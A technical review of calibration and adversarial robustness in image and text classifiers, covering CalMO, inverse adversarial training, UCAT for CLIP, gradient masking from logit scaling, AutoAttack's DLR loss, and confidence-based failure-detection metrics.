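Morosini and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps (about 28 epochs) with three random seeds. They compared CalMO with cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss. Focal loss is a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to images the network already labels confidently. The SAM optimiser searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The table gives test ECE in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

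| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.1 (75.2) | 8.2 (81.0) | 2.9 (78.0) | 5.6 (80.1) |
| AdamW | 6.1 (80.7) | 5.9 (85.8) | 4.2 (80.5) | 4.5 (83.2) |
| Muon | 6.5 (80.3) | 4.5 (82.4) | 2.5 (78.7) | 1.9 (81.7) |
| SAM | 2.0 (85.0) | 6.7 (86.2) | 8.9 (84.0) | 1.7 (85.8) |

CalMO lowers ECE with every optimiser, but for SAM the gain is smaller than the variation between seeds. Focal loss gives better calibration than CalMO with SGD and AdamW, and takes less compute because it needs no attack. CalMO's advantage is that it avoids the large loss of calibration that label smoothing and focal loss both cause with SAM.

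Muon was the only optimiser for which all three loss terms together were clearly better than two. Its ECE was 4.6% with the gradient penalty alone, 5.2% with the divergence alone and 1.9% with both. With each of the other optimisers, adding just one of the two gave an ECE at least as low as the full loss. The Muon result agrees with the fragile-margin explanation, since Muon produces unusually large training margins and overconfident test predictions.

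The accuracies are well below the 91.4% of the similar ResNet-29 in Qin's experiments, so the networks may not be representative of fully trained ones. More importantly, Morosini and colleagues report neither robust accuracy nor ECE on attacked images. Their results show that a little adversarial training can reduce the overconfidence of standard networks on clean images. Networks adversarially trained at full strength are usually underconfident on clean images, and a stronger divergence term would probably lower their confidence further.

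### Inverse adversarial training

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, address underconfidence directly. Their attack looks for a small perturbation δ that keeps the prediction correct but makes the network as unsure as possible. It minimises

CE(p(x + δ), y) + λ · CE(p(x + δ), u)

where u is the uniform distribution over the K classes. The first term keeps the true label on top and the second flattens the output. Setting the derivative with respect to the logits to zero gives the output at the minimum:

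p_y = (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ), and (λ/K) / (1 + λ) for every other class

This is exactly a smoothed label with α = λ/(1 + λ). With ten classes and λ = 5, the true class gets 0.25 and the others 0.083 each. A larger λ would lower confidence further but also shrink the true class's lead, which is 1/(1 + λ), so more images would change label. Cheng and colleagues compared values from 1 to 10 and chose 5.

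The defence, inverse adversarial training, then trains on these perturbed images with their ordinary one-hot labels, so the gradient pushes confidence up where the attack produced low confidence. When it is combined with ordinary adversarial training, the network trains both on perturbed images it misclassifies and on ones it classifies correctly but with low confidence. Underconfidence adversarial training has a similar aim.

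Inverse and ordinary adversarial examples are more similar than the name "inverse" suggests. An inverse example with p_y = 0.25 has a cross-entropy of 1.39, far above that of a confident clean prediction, and lies partway along the path that an ordinary attack takes towards a wrong label. This would explain why a network trained only on inverse examples had some resistance to PGD, though less than one trained on PGD examples.

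Cheng and colleagues measure miscalibration with a signed score. Their formula defines it as accuracy minus confidence, but they describe positive values as overconfidence, and their results fit only confidence minus accuracy. For instance, they report a score of 0.85 for an ordinary network under PGD at ε = 0.02, where accuracy must be low and confidence high. Taking the score as confidence minus accuracy, the inverse attack at ε = 0.03 gave a ResNet-18 a score of −0.69. If nearly all its predictions stayed correct, its mean confidence was about 0.3, close to the target of 0.25. Perturbations made for one architecture hardly affected others, which scored between 0.02 and 0.07.

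Their comparison uses CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s and perturbation budgets from 0.02 to 0.1 (about 5/255 to 25/255). Most of its results appear only as curves:

- Under the inverse attack, networks trained to lower their confidence on all perturbed images were more underconfident than an ordinary network. PGD training gave some protection, and inverse training gave the most. The combined method was about as good, and better for budgets below 0.08.
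- Under PGD, the combined network was as robust as the one trained on PGD alone. The lowest calibration error belonged to confidence-calibrated adversarial training, whose low confidence matches its low accuracy on attacked images.

These results support the claim that combined training defends against both attacks, but they do not show that it corrects the usual underconfidence on clean images, because the budgets start at 0.02 and Cheng and colleagues report no ECE. In the paper's first version, the two tables that compare the methods under the inverse attack and another attack have no entries. It is also unclear what combined training does after robust overfitting begins. Inverse training rewards high confidence around every training image, so late in training it could add to the overconfidence on attacked test images.

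### UCAT and attacks that lower CLIP's entropy

CLIP is trained on pairs of images and texts, so it can classify images without training on a task's labels. One network maps the image to a unit vector, and another maps a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", to a unit vector. The logit of a class is the cosine similarity of the two vectors divided by a temperature τ, which can be as low as 0.01 after training.

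Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack lower the entropy of CLIP's output on most of 16 datasets, so its predictions become both wrong and more certain. They do not derive a cause, but the attack objective is a likely one. PGD maximises the cross-entropy of the true label, so it keeps changing the image after the prediction has changed, and the loss grows as a wrong class gains probability. With a temperature of τ = 0.01, tiny changes in similarity can greatly increase confidence. Suppose the correct class leads nine others by 0.02 in cosine similarity on a clean image. The logit gap is 2 and the confidence is 0.45. If the attack gives a wrong class a lead of 0.05, the confidence is 0.94. Entropy falls when CLIP favours the wrong class on the attacked image more strongly than it favoured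 the correct class on the clean image, which happens most easily on datasets where CLIP was already unsure.

The defence, UCAT, describes CLIP's output with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter αₖ per class, which evidential methods interpret as the evidence for that class. The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. The parameters (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) both give average probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but with the second set the probabilities are almost certain to be near those averages. A single softmax output cannot represent this difference.

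The expected entropy of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image. The ratio K/(α₀ + K) measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of evidence. In the example, this ratio is 3/7 = 0.43 for the first set of parameters and 3/403 = 0.007 for the second.

Lu and colleagues convert the cosine similarity cₖ between the image and class k into evidence as follows:

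αₖ = exp((cₖ + 1) / τ′), with τ′ = 0.07

Adding 1 makes the exponent at least zero, so αₖ is at least 1. The average probabilities αₖ/α₀ equal a softmax over the similarities divided by τ′. If τ′ = τ, they equal CLIP's output. With τ = 0.01 and τ′ = 0.07, they equal CLIP's output after temperature scaling with T = 7.

The training loss is

L = CE(x′) + λ · KL(Dir(α(x′)) ‖ Dir(α(x)))

The first term moves the attacked image x′ towards the text of its true class. The second makes the Dirichlet distribution for the attacked image match the one for the clean image. It penalises some changes that the TRADES term misses, because the TRADES term compares only softmax outputs. For example, if an attack lowers the similarity to every class by 0.05, the softmax output stays the same, but the evidence falls by about half, since exp(−0.05/0.07) ≈ 0.49.

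Lu and colleagues fine-tune only the image encoder on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet. The lighter setting uses two PGD steps with ε = 1/255 for training and AutoAttack with the same budget for testing. The stronger setting uses ten steps and ε = 2/255. TeCoA trains with only the first term of the UCAT loss, TGA-ZSR adds text guidance for the network's attention, and PMG-AFT uses the original CLIP as a guide.

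| Method | Clean, lighter | Attacked, lighter | Clean, stronger | Attacked, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 64.45% | 0.51% | 64.45% | 0.07% |
| TeCoA | 43.83% | 28.74% | 36.72% | 19.48% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.72% | 17.88% | 53.32% | 2.06% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.91% | 30.52% | 53.25% | 12.30% |
| UCAT | 54.17% | 30.58% | 45.21% | 20.67% |

In the lighter setting, UCAT mainly improves clean accuracy, since its robust accuracy is practically the same as that of TGA-ZSR. In the stronger setting, it is the most robust method but is less accurate than TGA-ZSR on clean images. When Lu and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet distributions with softmax outputs, clean accuracy fell from 54.17% to about 45%, and accuracy under attack fell from 30.58% to about 29%. Reversing the direction of the divergence was worse than leaving the divergence term out (36.72% and 24.36%).

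UCAT clearly fails on two datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, its accuracy under AutoAttack in the lighter setting was 2.26%, compared with 11.42% for TeCoA. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, it was 29.51%, compared with 46.79%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to these images being far from CLIP's training data, which leaves little reliable structure to preserve. The temperature τ′ also affects the results. With τ′ = 0.05, UCAT reached 11.42% on EuroSAT and 45.69% on PCAM, but its average clean accuracy was 7.5 points lower.

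The evidence on calibration is harder to assess. Attacked images have lower entropy than clean ones less consistently than in the original CLIP. A plot without numerical values shows lower average ECE for UCAT than for the other methods under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255, but accuracy there is only about 20%, so ECE mostly depends on how confident the mistakes are. Lu and colleagues do not report ECE on clean images, but they find that fine-tuning raises the entropy of clean CIFAR-10 predictions, while clean accuracy in the lighter setting falls from 88.03% to 81.81%. Whether the network is then underconfident depends on whether its confidence falls more than its accuracy.

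The epistemic uncertainty values also need some caution. With typical similarities, the evidence is so large that K/(α₀ + K) is practically zero, so Lu and colleagues use a different temperature and a softplus function to obtain usable values. They argue that this changes the size of the values but not their order. If the softplus replaces the exponential, the order of the classes within one image stays the same, but the order of total evidence across images can change. For instance, the exponents (3, 0) give more total evidence than (2, 2) with the exponential (21.1 against 14.8) but less with the softplus (3.7 against 4.3).

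### Which miscalibration each objective reduces

The methods have little overlap in what their authors tested:

| Method | Calibration results | Robust accuracy | Test attack aimed at confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalMO | Lower ECE on clean images | Not reported | None |
| Inverse adversarial training | Smaller signed error under the inverse attack | Under PGD, as curves | The inverse attack |
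| UCAT | Lower ECE under AutoAttack, as a plot | Under five attacks | None |

Of these methods, only Tomani and Buettner's has results on shifted data. CalMO reduces overconfidence on clean images, UCAT reduces overconfidence on attacked images, and inverse training reduces the underconfidence that an attacker can cause. As with softened labels, none of the results include ECE on both clean and attacked images for the same robust network.

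Only Cheng and colleagues test with an attack on confidence, and they train their networks on the same attack. An attacker could change λ, or raise confidence on wrong predictions instead of lowering it on right ones. Adversarial calibration training goes further by training on attacks that target calibration error.

Lu and colleagues use five attacks, including two that they call adaptive, but all five try to lower accuracy, so the accuracy results are better supported than the calibration results. Their version of AutoAttack also includes only its two gradient-based attacks on the loss and leaves out the random search. A test adapted to UCAT would look for a wrong prediction whose total evidence is as high as on the clean image, because the training term penalises changes in evidence and such an example would be the hardest to recognise. For CalMO, ordinary PGD at the full budget of 8/255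 would be a more demanding test than any that Morosini and colleagues report.

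## Confidence changes that only look like robustness

Label smoothing raised accuracy more under PGD than under AutoAttack, and extreme confidence alone can produce such a gap. A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss, which is unusable when the network's outputs barely change with the image. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples exist, a problem known as gradient masking.

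Temperature scaling is the clearest case, because it changes confidence without affecting true robust accuracy. The proof takes two lines:

1. For any T > 0, zⱼ/T > zₖ/T exactly when zⱼ > zₖ, so every input x′ keeps its predicted label.
2. An image is robust if all x′ within the threat model get the correct label, so the set of robust images does not depend on T.

If accuracy under attack changes with the temperature, the attack is at fault.

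### Saturated and flattened outputs

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of softmax probabilities minus the label. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of 0. The table shows the gradient computed in 32-bit arithmetic after both logits are multiplied by 1, 10 and 100.

| Factor | Exact probability of the wrong class | Computed gradient, true class | Computed gradient, wrong class |
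|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | −0.119 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are rounding errors. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains that 32-bit numbers can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but anything below about 10⁻⁷ disappears when added to 1. At a factor of 10, the true class's probability therefore rounds to exactly 1, and its part of the gradient vanishes. PGD then raises the wrong class's logit but ignores pixel changes that would lower the true class's. At a factor of 100, the whole gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. In exact arithmetic, neither factor would affect PGD here, because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

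Very small logits cause a different problem. Multiplying logits of 2 and 0 by one millionth gives probabilities of 0.5000005 and 0.4999995. The gradient is still large, at −0.5 and 0.5, so a gradient attack on two classes should work. With ten classes, the gradient pushes almost equally towards all nine wrong ones, and rounding obscures the tiny differences that would identify the nearest. Attacks that compare probabilities before and after a change to the input are affected more, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so small changes in probability are rounded away.

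Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated saturation on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. On the whole test set, the network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under their cross-entropy attack, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

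### The logit-ratio loss in AutoAttack

Rescaling works if the evaluator knows a good factor. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derives one that minimises the effect of floating-point errors on the cross-entropy gradient. Croce and Hein instead designed a loss that does not depend on the scale at all, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

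DLR = −(z_y − max over j ≠ y of zⱼ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5 but increases the margin, which the Carlini–Wagner loss uses, a hundredfold. DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the prediction is right and is positive when it is wrong. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because with the second-largest the ratio would be −1 for every correct prediction.

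AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which tries nine wrong classes in turn and also needs the fourth-largest logit. Neither version works on two-class problems. Across 49 defended networks, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse. The full ensemble gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and more than 10 points lower in 13 cases.

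### Miscalibrated text classifiers

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, studied the problem in text classification, where attacks replace words or characters. They fine-tuned three language encoders (DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT) on datasets including Rotten Tomatoes, a two-class set of film reviews. They made some classifiers extremely overconfident or underconfident by applying a temperature at test time.

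Adversarial training can also produce overconfidence unintentionally. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that combines the gradients of several attacks, produced classifiers with an average confidence of 99.97%, compared with 97.08% after ordinary training. The cause was a step that rescales every weight update to the same length. Replacing it with ordinary gradient clipping lowered the confidence to 97.16%. Rescaling probably raises confidence because it keeps updates large even when the loss is nearly zero, so the logits keep growing.

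To undo the masking, Raina and colleagues fitted a temperature on clean validation examples, as Guo and colleagues did. They then attacked a copy of the classifier rescaled with that temperature and tested the resulting examples on the original. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under three attacks. Textfooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters.

| Classifier | Attack run on | Textfooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
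|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Made overconfident | Original | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| | Recalibrated copy | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| DDi-AT | Original | 56.54% | 61.07% | 66.73% |
| | Recalibrated copy | 18.36% | 23.08% | 22.89% |
| Made underconfident | Original | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| | Recalibrated copy | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
| | Copy with optimised temperature | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

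Overconfidence roughly tripled the apparent robustness, and simple recalibration removed nearly all of the gain. Accuracy under a fourth attack, BAE, rose much less, from 31.39% to 37.71%. Adversarial training with PGD and rescaled updates also looked more robust than it was, but it kept an advantage of about 5 points under PWWS and DeepWordBug after recalibration.

Raina and colleagues also measured how confidence affects the attacks' search. Textfooler and PWWS first rank the words of a text by their influence on the output. The average correlation between the rankings for the ordinary and overconfident classifiers was only 0.29 for Textfooler and 0.28 for PWWS, although the classifiers differ only in temperature. With two classes, confidence always rises with the logit gap, so in exact arithmetic a ranking by drop in confidence would not change. Rounding is therefore a likely cause.

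Simple recalibration did not work on the underconfident classifier, whose average confidence was 50.00007% before the temperature T was fitted and 50.00004% after. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas for an overconfident model it can be any value above 1. The small gradient is probably also a factor. An average confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a logit gap of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the loss hardly changes with T. If plain gradient descent starts at T = 1, the 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 lower T by less than 0.0001, but it needs to fall to about 10⁻⁶.

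Their second method searches directly for the temperature at which an attack on validation examples succeeds most often. Accuracy under attack is almost a convex function of the temperature, so a one-dimensional search finds the minimum. They ran the search using only DeepWordBug, but the temperature it found also made the other attacks effective again. The search is much slower than simple recalibration, and it would make an attacker who has to query someone else's system easier to detect.

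### Label smoothing and logit squeezing as substitutes

Before these results, a drop in confidence had looked like a cheap route to robustness. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimated the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the label from class y to class k as

(z_y − zₖ) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓzₖ‖₁

A classifier's robustness can be estimated by dividing its logit gap by the rate at which a perturbation can close that gap. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues observed that adversarial training shrinks the gap but shrinks the rate much more. They tried to get the same effect without attacks, using heavy label smoothing or logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits. Neither method alone gave any robustness to PGD on MNIST, but results improved sharply when they also added Gaussian noise to the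 training images.

On CIFAR-10, a squeezed network reached 52.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 92.68% on clean images, compared with 45.84% and 87.25% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. But when Shafahi and colleagues attacked a similar squeezed network with 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell from 52.30% to 40.94%. They acknowledged that squeezed networks were less robust to such attacks than adversarially trained ones. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, Mądry's network kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

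One label-smoothed network had 33.89% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 2.04% under a one-step attack with the same budget. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 2.04%, and PGD missed adversarial examples for nearly all the inputs it left correctly classified.

### When TRADES overestimates robustness

Later analyses judged logit squeezing and the related logit pairing unreliable, according to Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. Logit pairing pulls the outputs for clean and attacked images together, as the TRADES penalty does, so Li and colleagues tested whether TRADES has the same weakness. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a penalty weight 1/λ of 3 and varied only the random seed. Some runs were normal, and others looked better under PGD but were only half as robust:

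| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | DLR attack | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 21.28% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 18.85% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Selecting the run or checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy would favour the unstable network. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square, the random-search attack. With a batch size of 256, all ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at 1/λ = 1, seven of ten at 3 and none at 6. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at 1/λ = 1 and none at the higher weights. The usual CIFAR-10 setting of 1/λ = 6 therefore seems fairly safe, but weaker penalties and datasets with more classes need checking.

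Li and colleagues trace these failures to a jagged loss surface around the images, on which gradient steps point in inconsistent directions. Logit scale does not explain them, because the DLR attack, which is immune to it, still left the unstable network with 18.85% accuracy, far above the 12.15% under Square. The network overfits to the attack used in training, and in some epochs it labelled attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches after signs of trouble appeared restored normal behaviour, with 24.50% accuracy under PGD and 19.99% under AutoAttack.

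### Temperature during training

A temperature inside the training loss changes the weights that the network learns, unlike one applied after training. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, show this from the gradient. Each wrong class pushes on the image's features in proportion to its softmax probability. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the second class supplies 88% of the push from the wrong classes at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Low temperatures concentrate learning on the most confusable class, while high temperatures spread it over all classes and also make the gradient smaller.

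Xuan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased clean accuracy from 94.26% to 95.05% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 94.29%. The gain in clean accuracy may be real, but the robustness is almost certainly an illusion, because the temperature-100 network had only 37.32% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Even this figure is probably too high, since the same attack left the temperature-1 network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to 0%.

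They removed the temperature before the attack and argue that the gradients were therefore not weakened. But removing a training temperature of 100 multiplies the logits by 100, which is the saturated case in the first table. They concede that the networks do not resist targeted attacks. When they added a temperature to adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% to 49.16% at T = 70, but they report no results for other attacks in this experiment.

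Raina and colleagues tested the idea more carefully by recalibrating before each attack. Training with a temperature of 200 raised the accuracy of an otherwise ordinary text classifier from 18.79% to 26.83% under Textfooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, and lowered its clean accuracy by one point. Some of this gain is probably genuine, although they used the simple recalibration here rather than the stronger search. They suggest that a high temperature forces the network to push its logits further apart. By Shafahi's ratio, larger gaps would help only if the gradients grew less than the gaps did.

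### Checks before a calibration method claims robustness

These failures suggest a minimum set of tests:

1. If the method only rescales the logits of a finished network, robust accuracy cannot change, and the paper should report the original figure.
2. If it changes training, attack copies of the network with logits multiplied by a wide range of factors, and test the examples on the original. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. For underconfident networks, choose the factor by attack success, since a fit to cross-entropy may fail.
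3. Add a scale-invariant loss where there are enough classes, and an attack that uses no gradients. Examples made for another network are a weak substitute. Against DDi-AT, examples from the ordinary classifier left accuracy at about 50%, compared with about 20% after recalibration.
4. Look for impossible orderings, such as a one-step attack beating PGD or Square beating a gradient attack, and for large drops when PGD takes more steps. Passing a single check is weak evidence. Shafahi's squeezed network fell to 0% under an unlimited budget, as it should, and its loss surface looked smooth, yet 20-step PGD still overstated its robustness by more than 11 points.
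5. Train with several random seeds and report the spread under the strongest attack.

A failed attack also lowers calibration error on attacked images, so this measure needs the same tests. Xuan's network has 94.29% accuracy under PGD. If it is almost certain of every prediction, its expected calibration error (ECE) under that attack is about 0.06. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduces its accuracy to 37.32%, and the same confidence would then give an ECE of about 0.63.

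## How well confidence separates correct from wrong predictions

Finding a classifier's mistakes from its confidence requires a good ranking, with higher confidence on correct predictions than on wrong ones. A classifier can have a low calibration error without ranking its predictions well. The table compares three hypothetical ten-class classifiers that each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly.

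| Classifier | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.90 on every image | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 1.00 on 500 images, all correct; 0.80 on the other 500, 400 of them correct | 0 | 0.78 |
| Underconfident | 0.45 when correct, 0.30 when wrong | 0.525 | 1.00 |

AUROC here is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The two-level classifier's mistakes all have a confidence of 0.80. Of its 900 correct predictions, 500 have higher confidence and 400 tie, so its AUROC is (500 + 200)/900 = 0.78. The constant classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its 100 wrong predictions. The underconfident classifier is badly calibrated, but a confidence threshold of 0.4 separates all its mistakes from its correct predictions.

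A calibrated classifier that makes mistakes cannot reach an AUROC of 1. With K classes, its confidence in a wrong prediction is at least 1/K, and calibration means that the fraction of correct predictions at any confidence level equals that level. Every wrong prediction therefore has the same confidence as some correct ones.

### The risk-coverage curve

Predictions can be filtered by accepting only those whose confidence is above a threshold. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines *coverage* as the share of predictions accepted and *risk* as the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold traces out the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) is small if the wrong predictions have the lowest confidence.

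The most confident of the ten predictions from the ECE calculation is wrong, so the curve starts at a risk of 1. Risk falls to 0.25 after four predictions, rises to 0.40 when the other mistake is included, and ends at 0.20, the overall error rate. The average risk over the ten steps is 0.377, compared with 0.20 for a random order and 0.031 for the best possible order. E-AURC, the excess over the best order, is 0.346. AUROC is 0.19 because the correct prediction has the higher confidence in 3 of the 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction.

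AUROC doesn't depend on how many mistakes a classifier makes. For this reason, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends AURC, which depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes may be safer to use even if its ranking is slightly worse.

### Temperature scaling can reorder images

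Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, if a three-class network gives image A logits of 1, 0 and −9, and image B logits of 1.5, 0 and 0, then A has the higher confidence at temperature 1 (0.73 versus 0.69), but B has the higher confidence at temperature 0.5 (0.91 versus 0.88).

| T | Confidence, A | Confidence, B |
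|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.514 |

Temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Image A has one close rival class, and image B has two that are further behind. At low temperatures, the order depends almost entirely on the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, which is larger for B. At high temperatures, it depends on the lead over the average logit, which is larger for A. If A is classified correctly and B is not, a temperature of 0.5 turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. This cannot happen with two classes, because confidence then always rises with the logit gap. Applying the same increasing function to every confidence value also leaves the order, and so AUROC, unchanged.

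### Robust and standard networks compared

Grabinski and colleagues tested how well softmax confidence predicts mistakes in their 71 robust networks and the standard counterparts. On clean CIFAR images, the average ROC curves are very similar for the two groups, but the areas under the curve (AUROCs) reported for individual networks are higher for the standard ones. The architectures are a small ResNet variant, PreActResNet-18, and WideResNet-28-10.

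| Network | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, standard | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust (Grabinski) | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust (Rebuffi) | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust (Dai) | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust (Carmon) | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

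Under PGD, the standard networks score far below 0.5, so they are more confident when wrong than when right. They get almost no predictions right, so these two values are probably based on few images, but the difference from the robust networks is very large.

The evidence on Squares, an attack the networks were not trained on, is less consistent. Grabinski and colleagues write at one point that robust networks predict their mistakes better than standard ones under this attack, but in their discussion they write that both groups do so equally well, which they see as a sign that robust networks overfit to the attacks used in training. In the table, the robust networks have an advantage of 0.07 to 0.16, much smaller than under PGD. The CIFAR version of Squares was probably weak, because standard networks were at least as accurate under it as robust ones. On ImageNet, Squares cut the accuracy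 of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 11.48%, while the robust networks kept 42% to 61%.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, confidence separated correct from wrong predictions slightly better on average for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones, but worse for corruptions that change colour and brightness, such as fog or contrast. On clean ImageNet images, the standard network separated correct from wrong predictions best. Under both attacks, the largest adversarially trained network did best and the smallest did worst.

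### How the training method changes the ranking

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared training methods under more uniform conditions. They trained WideResNet-34-10 and PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. Their six baselines were plain adversarial training (AT) and TRADES, each with and without adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), and two newer methods. IKL-AT uses Cui's loss, and TRADES-EMFF adds evidential outputs to TRADES. The benchmark includes no network with standard training, so it only compares robust methods with each other.

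Their main measure, AUGRC, is the area under a modified risk-coverage curve that counts accepted mistakes as a share of all images, not only of accepted ones. It can be split into two parts. Write a for accuracy and e for the error rate, 1 − a, and use a random image's score as the threshold:

1. With probability e, the threshold image is itself a mistake. On average, half of all mistakes then rank above it, which contributes e · e/2.
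2. With probability a, the threshold image is correct. A random mistake ranks above it with probability 1 − AUROC, which contributes a · e · (1 − AUROC).

The result is

AUGRC = e²/2 + a · e · (1 − AUROC)

The term e²/2 depends only on accuracy. The table below gives CIFAR-10 results for WideResNet-34-10 with basic augmentation, and the formula reproduces its AUGRC values. The attack is AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. EV-AT is Sournac and colleagues' own method.

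| Method | Accuracy, clean / attacked | AUROC, clean / attacked | AUGRC (%), clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.11% / 51.63% | 0.868 / 0.975 | 2.79 / 12.32 |
| AT-AWP | 85.28% / 53.57% | 0.851 / 0.966 | 2.96 / 11.64 |
| TRADES | 84.53% / 52.92% | 0.799 / 0.930 | 3.83 / 12.82 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89% / 55.85% | 0.810 / 0.939 | 3.58 / 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% / 56.18% | 0.814 / 0.932 | 3.48 / 11.27 |
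| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97% / 50.35% | 0.801 / 0.932 | 3.67 / 14.03 |
| EV-AT | 88.16% / 55.38% | 0.857 / 0.970 | 2.20 / 10.70 |

The methods that penalise differences between clean and attacked outputs (TRADES, its variants and IKL-AT) are worse than plain adversarial training at ranking their mistakes below their correct predictions by confidence, even when they are more robust. This supports Sournac and colleagues' claim that robust accuracy can improve while the ranking gets worse. IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP still have a lower (better) AUGRC under attack than the other four baselines, because their higher accuracy outweighs their worse ranking, although Sournac and colleagues describe both as comparatively weak on this measure.

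In Grabinski's results on clean images, the standard WideResNet-28-10 has 95.10% accuracy and an AUGRC of 0.43%, while Carmon's robust network has 89.69% accuracy and an AUGRC of 1.60%. By the formula, the standard network's lower AUGRC reflects both fewer mistakes and confidence that better separates those mistakes from correct predictions.

### Evidential adversarial training

EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, gives each class a Dirichlet parameter αₖ, as UCAT does for CLIP. Here αₖ is 1 plus a non-negative amount of evidence from the network, and S is the sum of the parameters. Each training step has three parts:

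1. Compute the parameters α for the clean image.
2. Run PGD to find the perturbed image whose log-parameters, log α′, differ most from log α.
3. Update the weights to lower L_EV(α, y) + β · D(log α, log α′), with β = 20.

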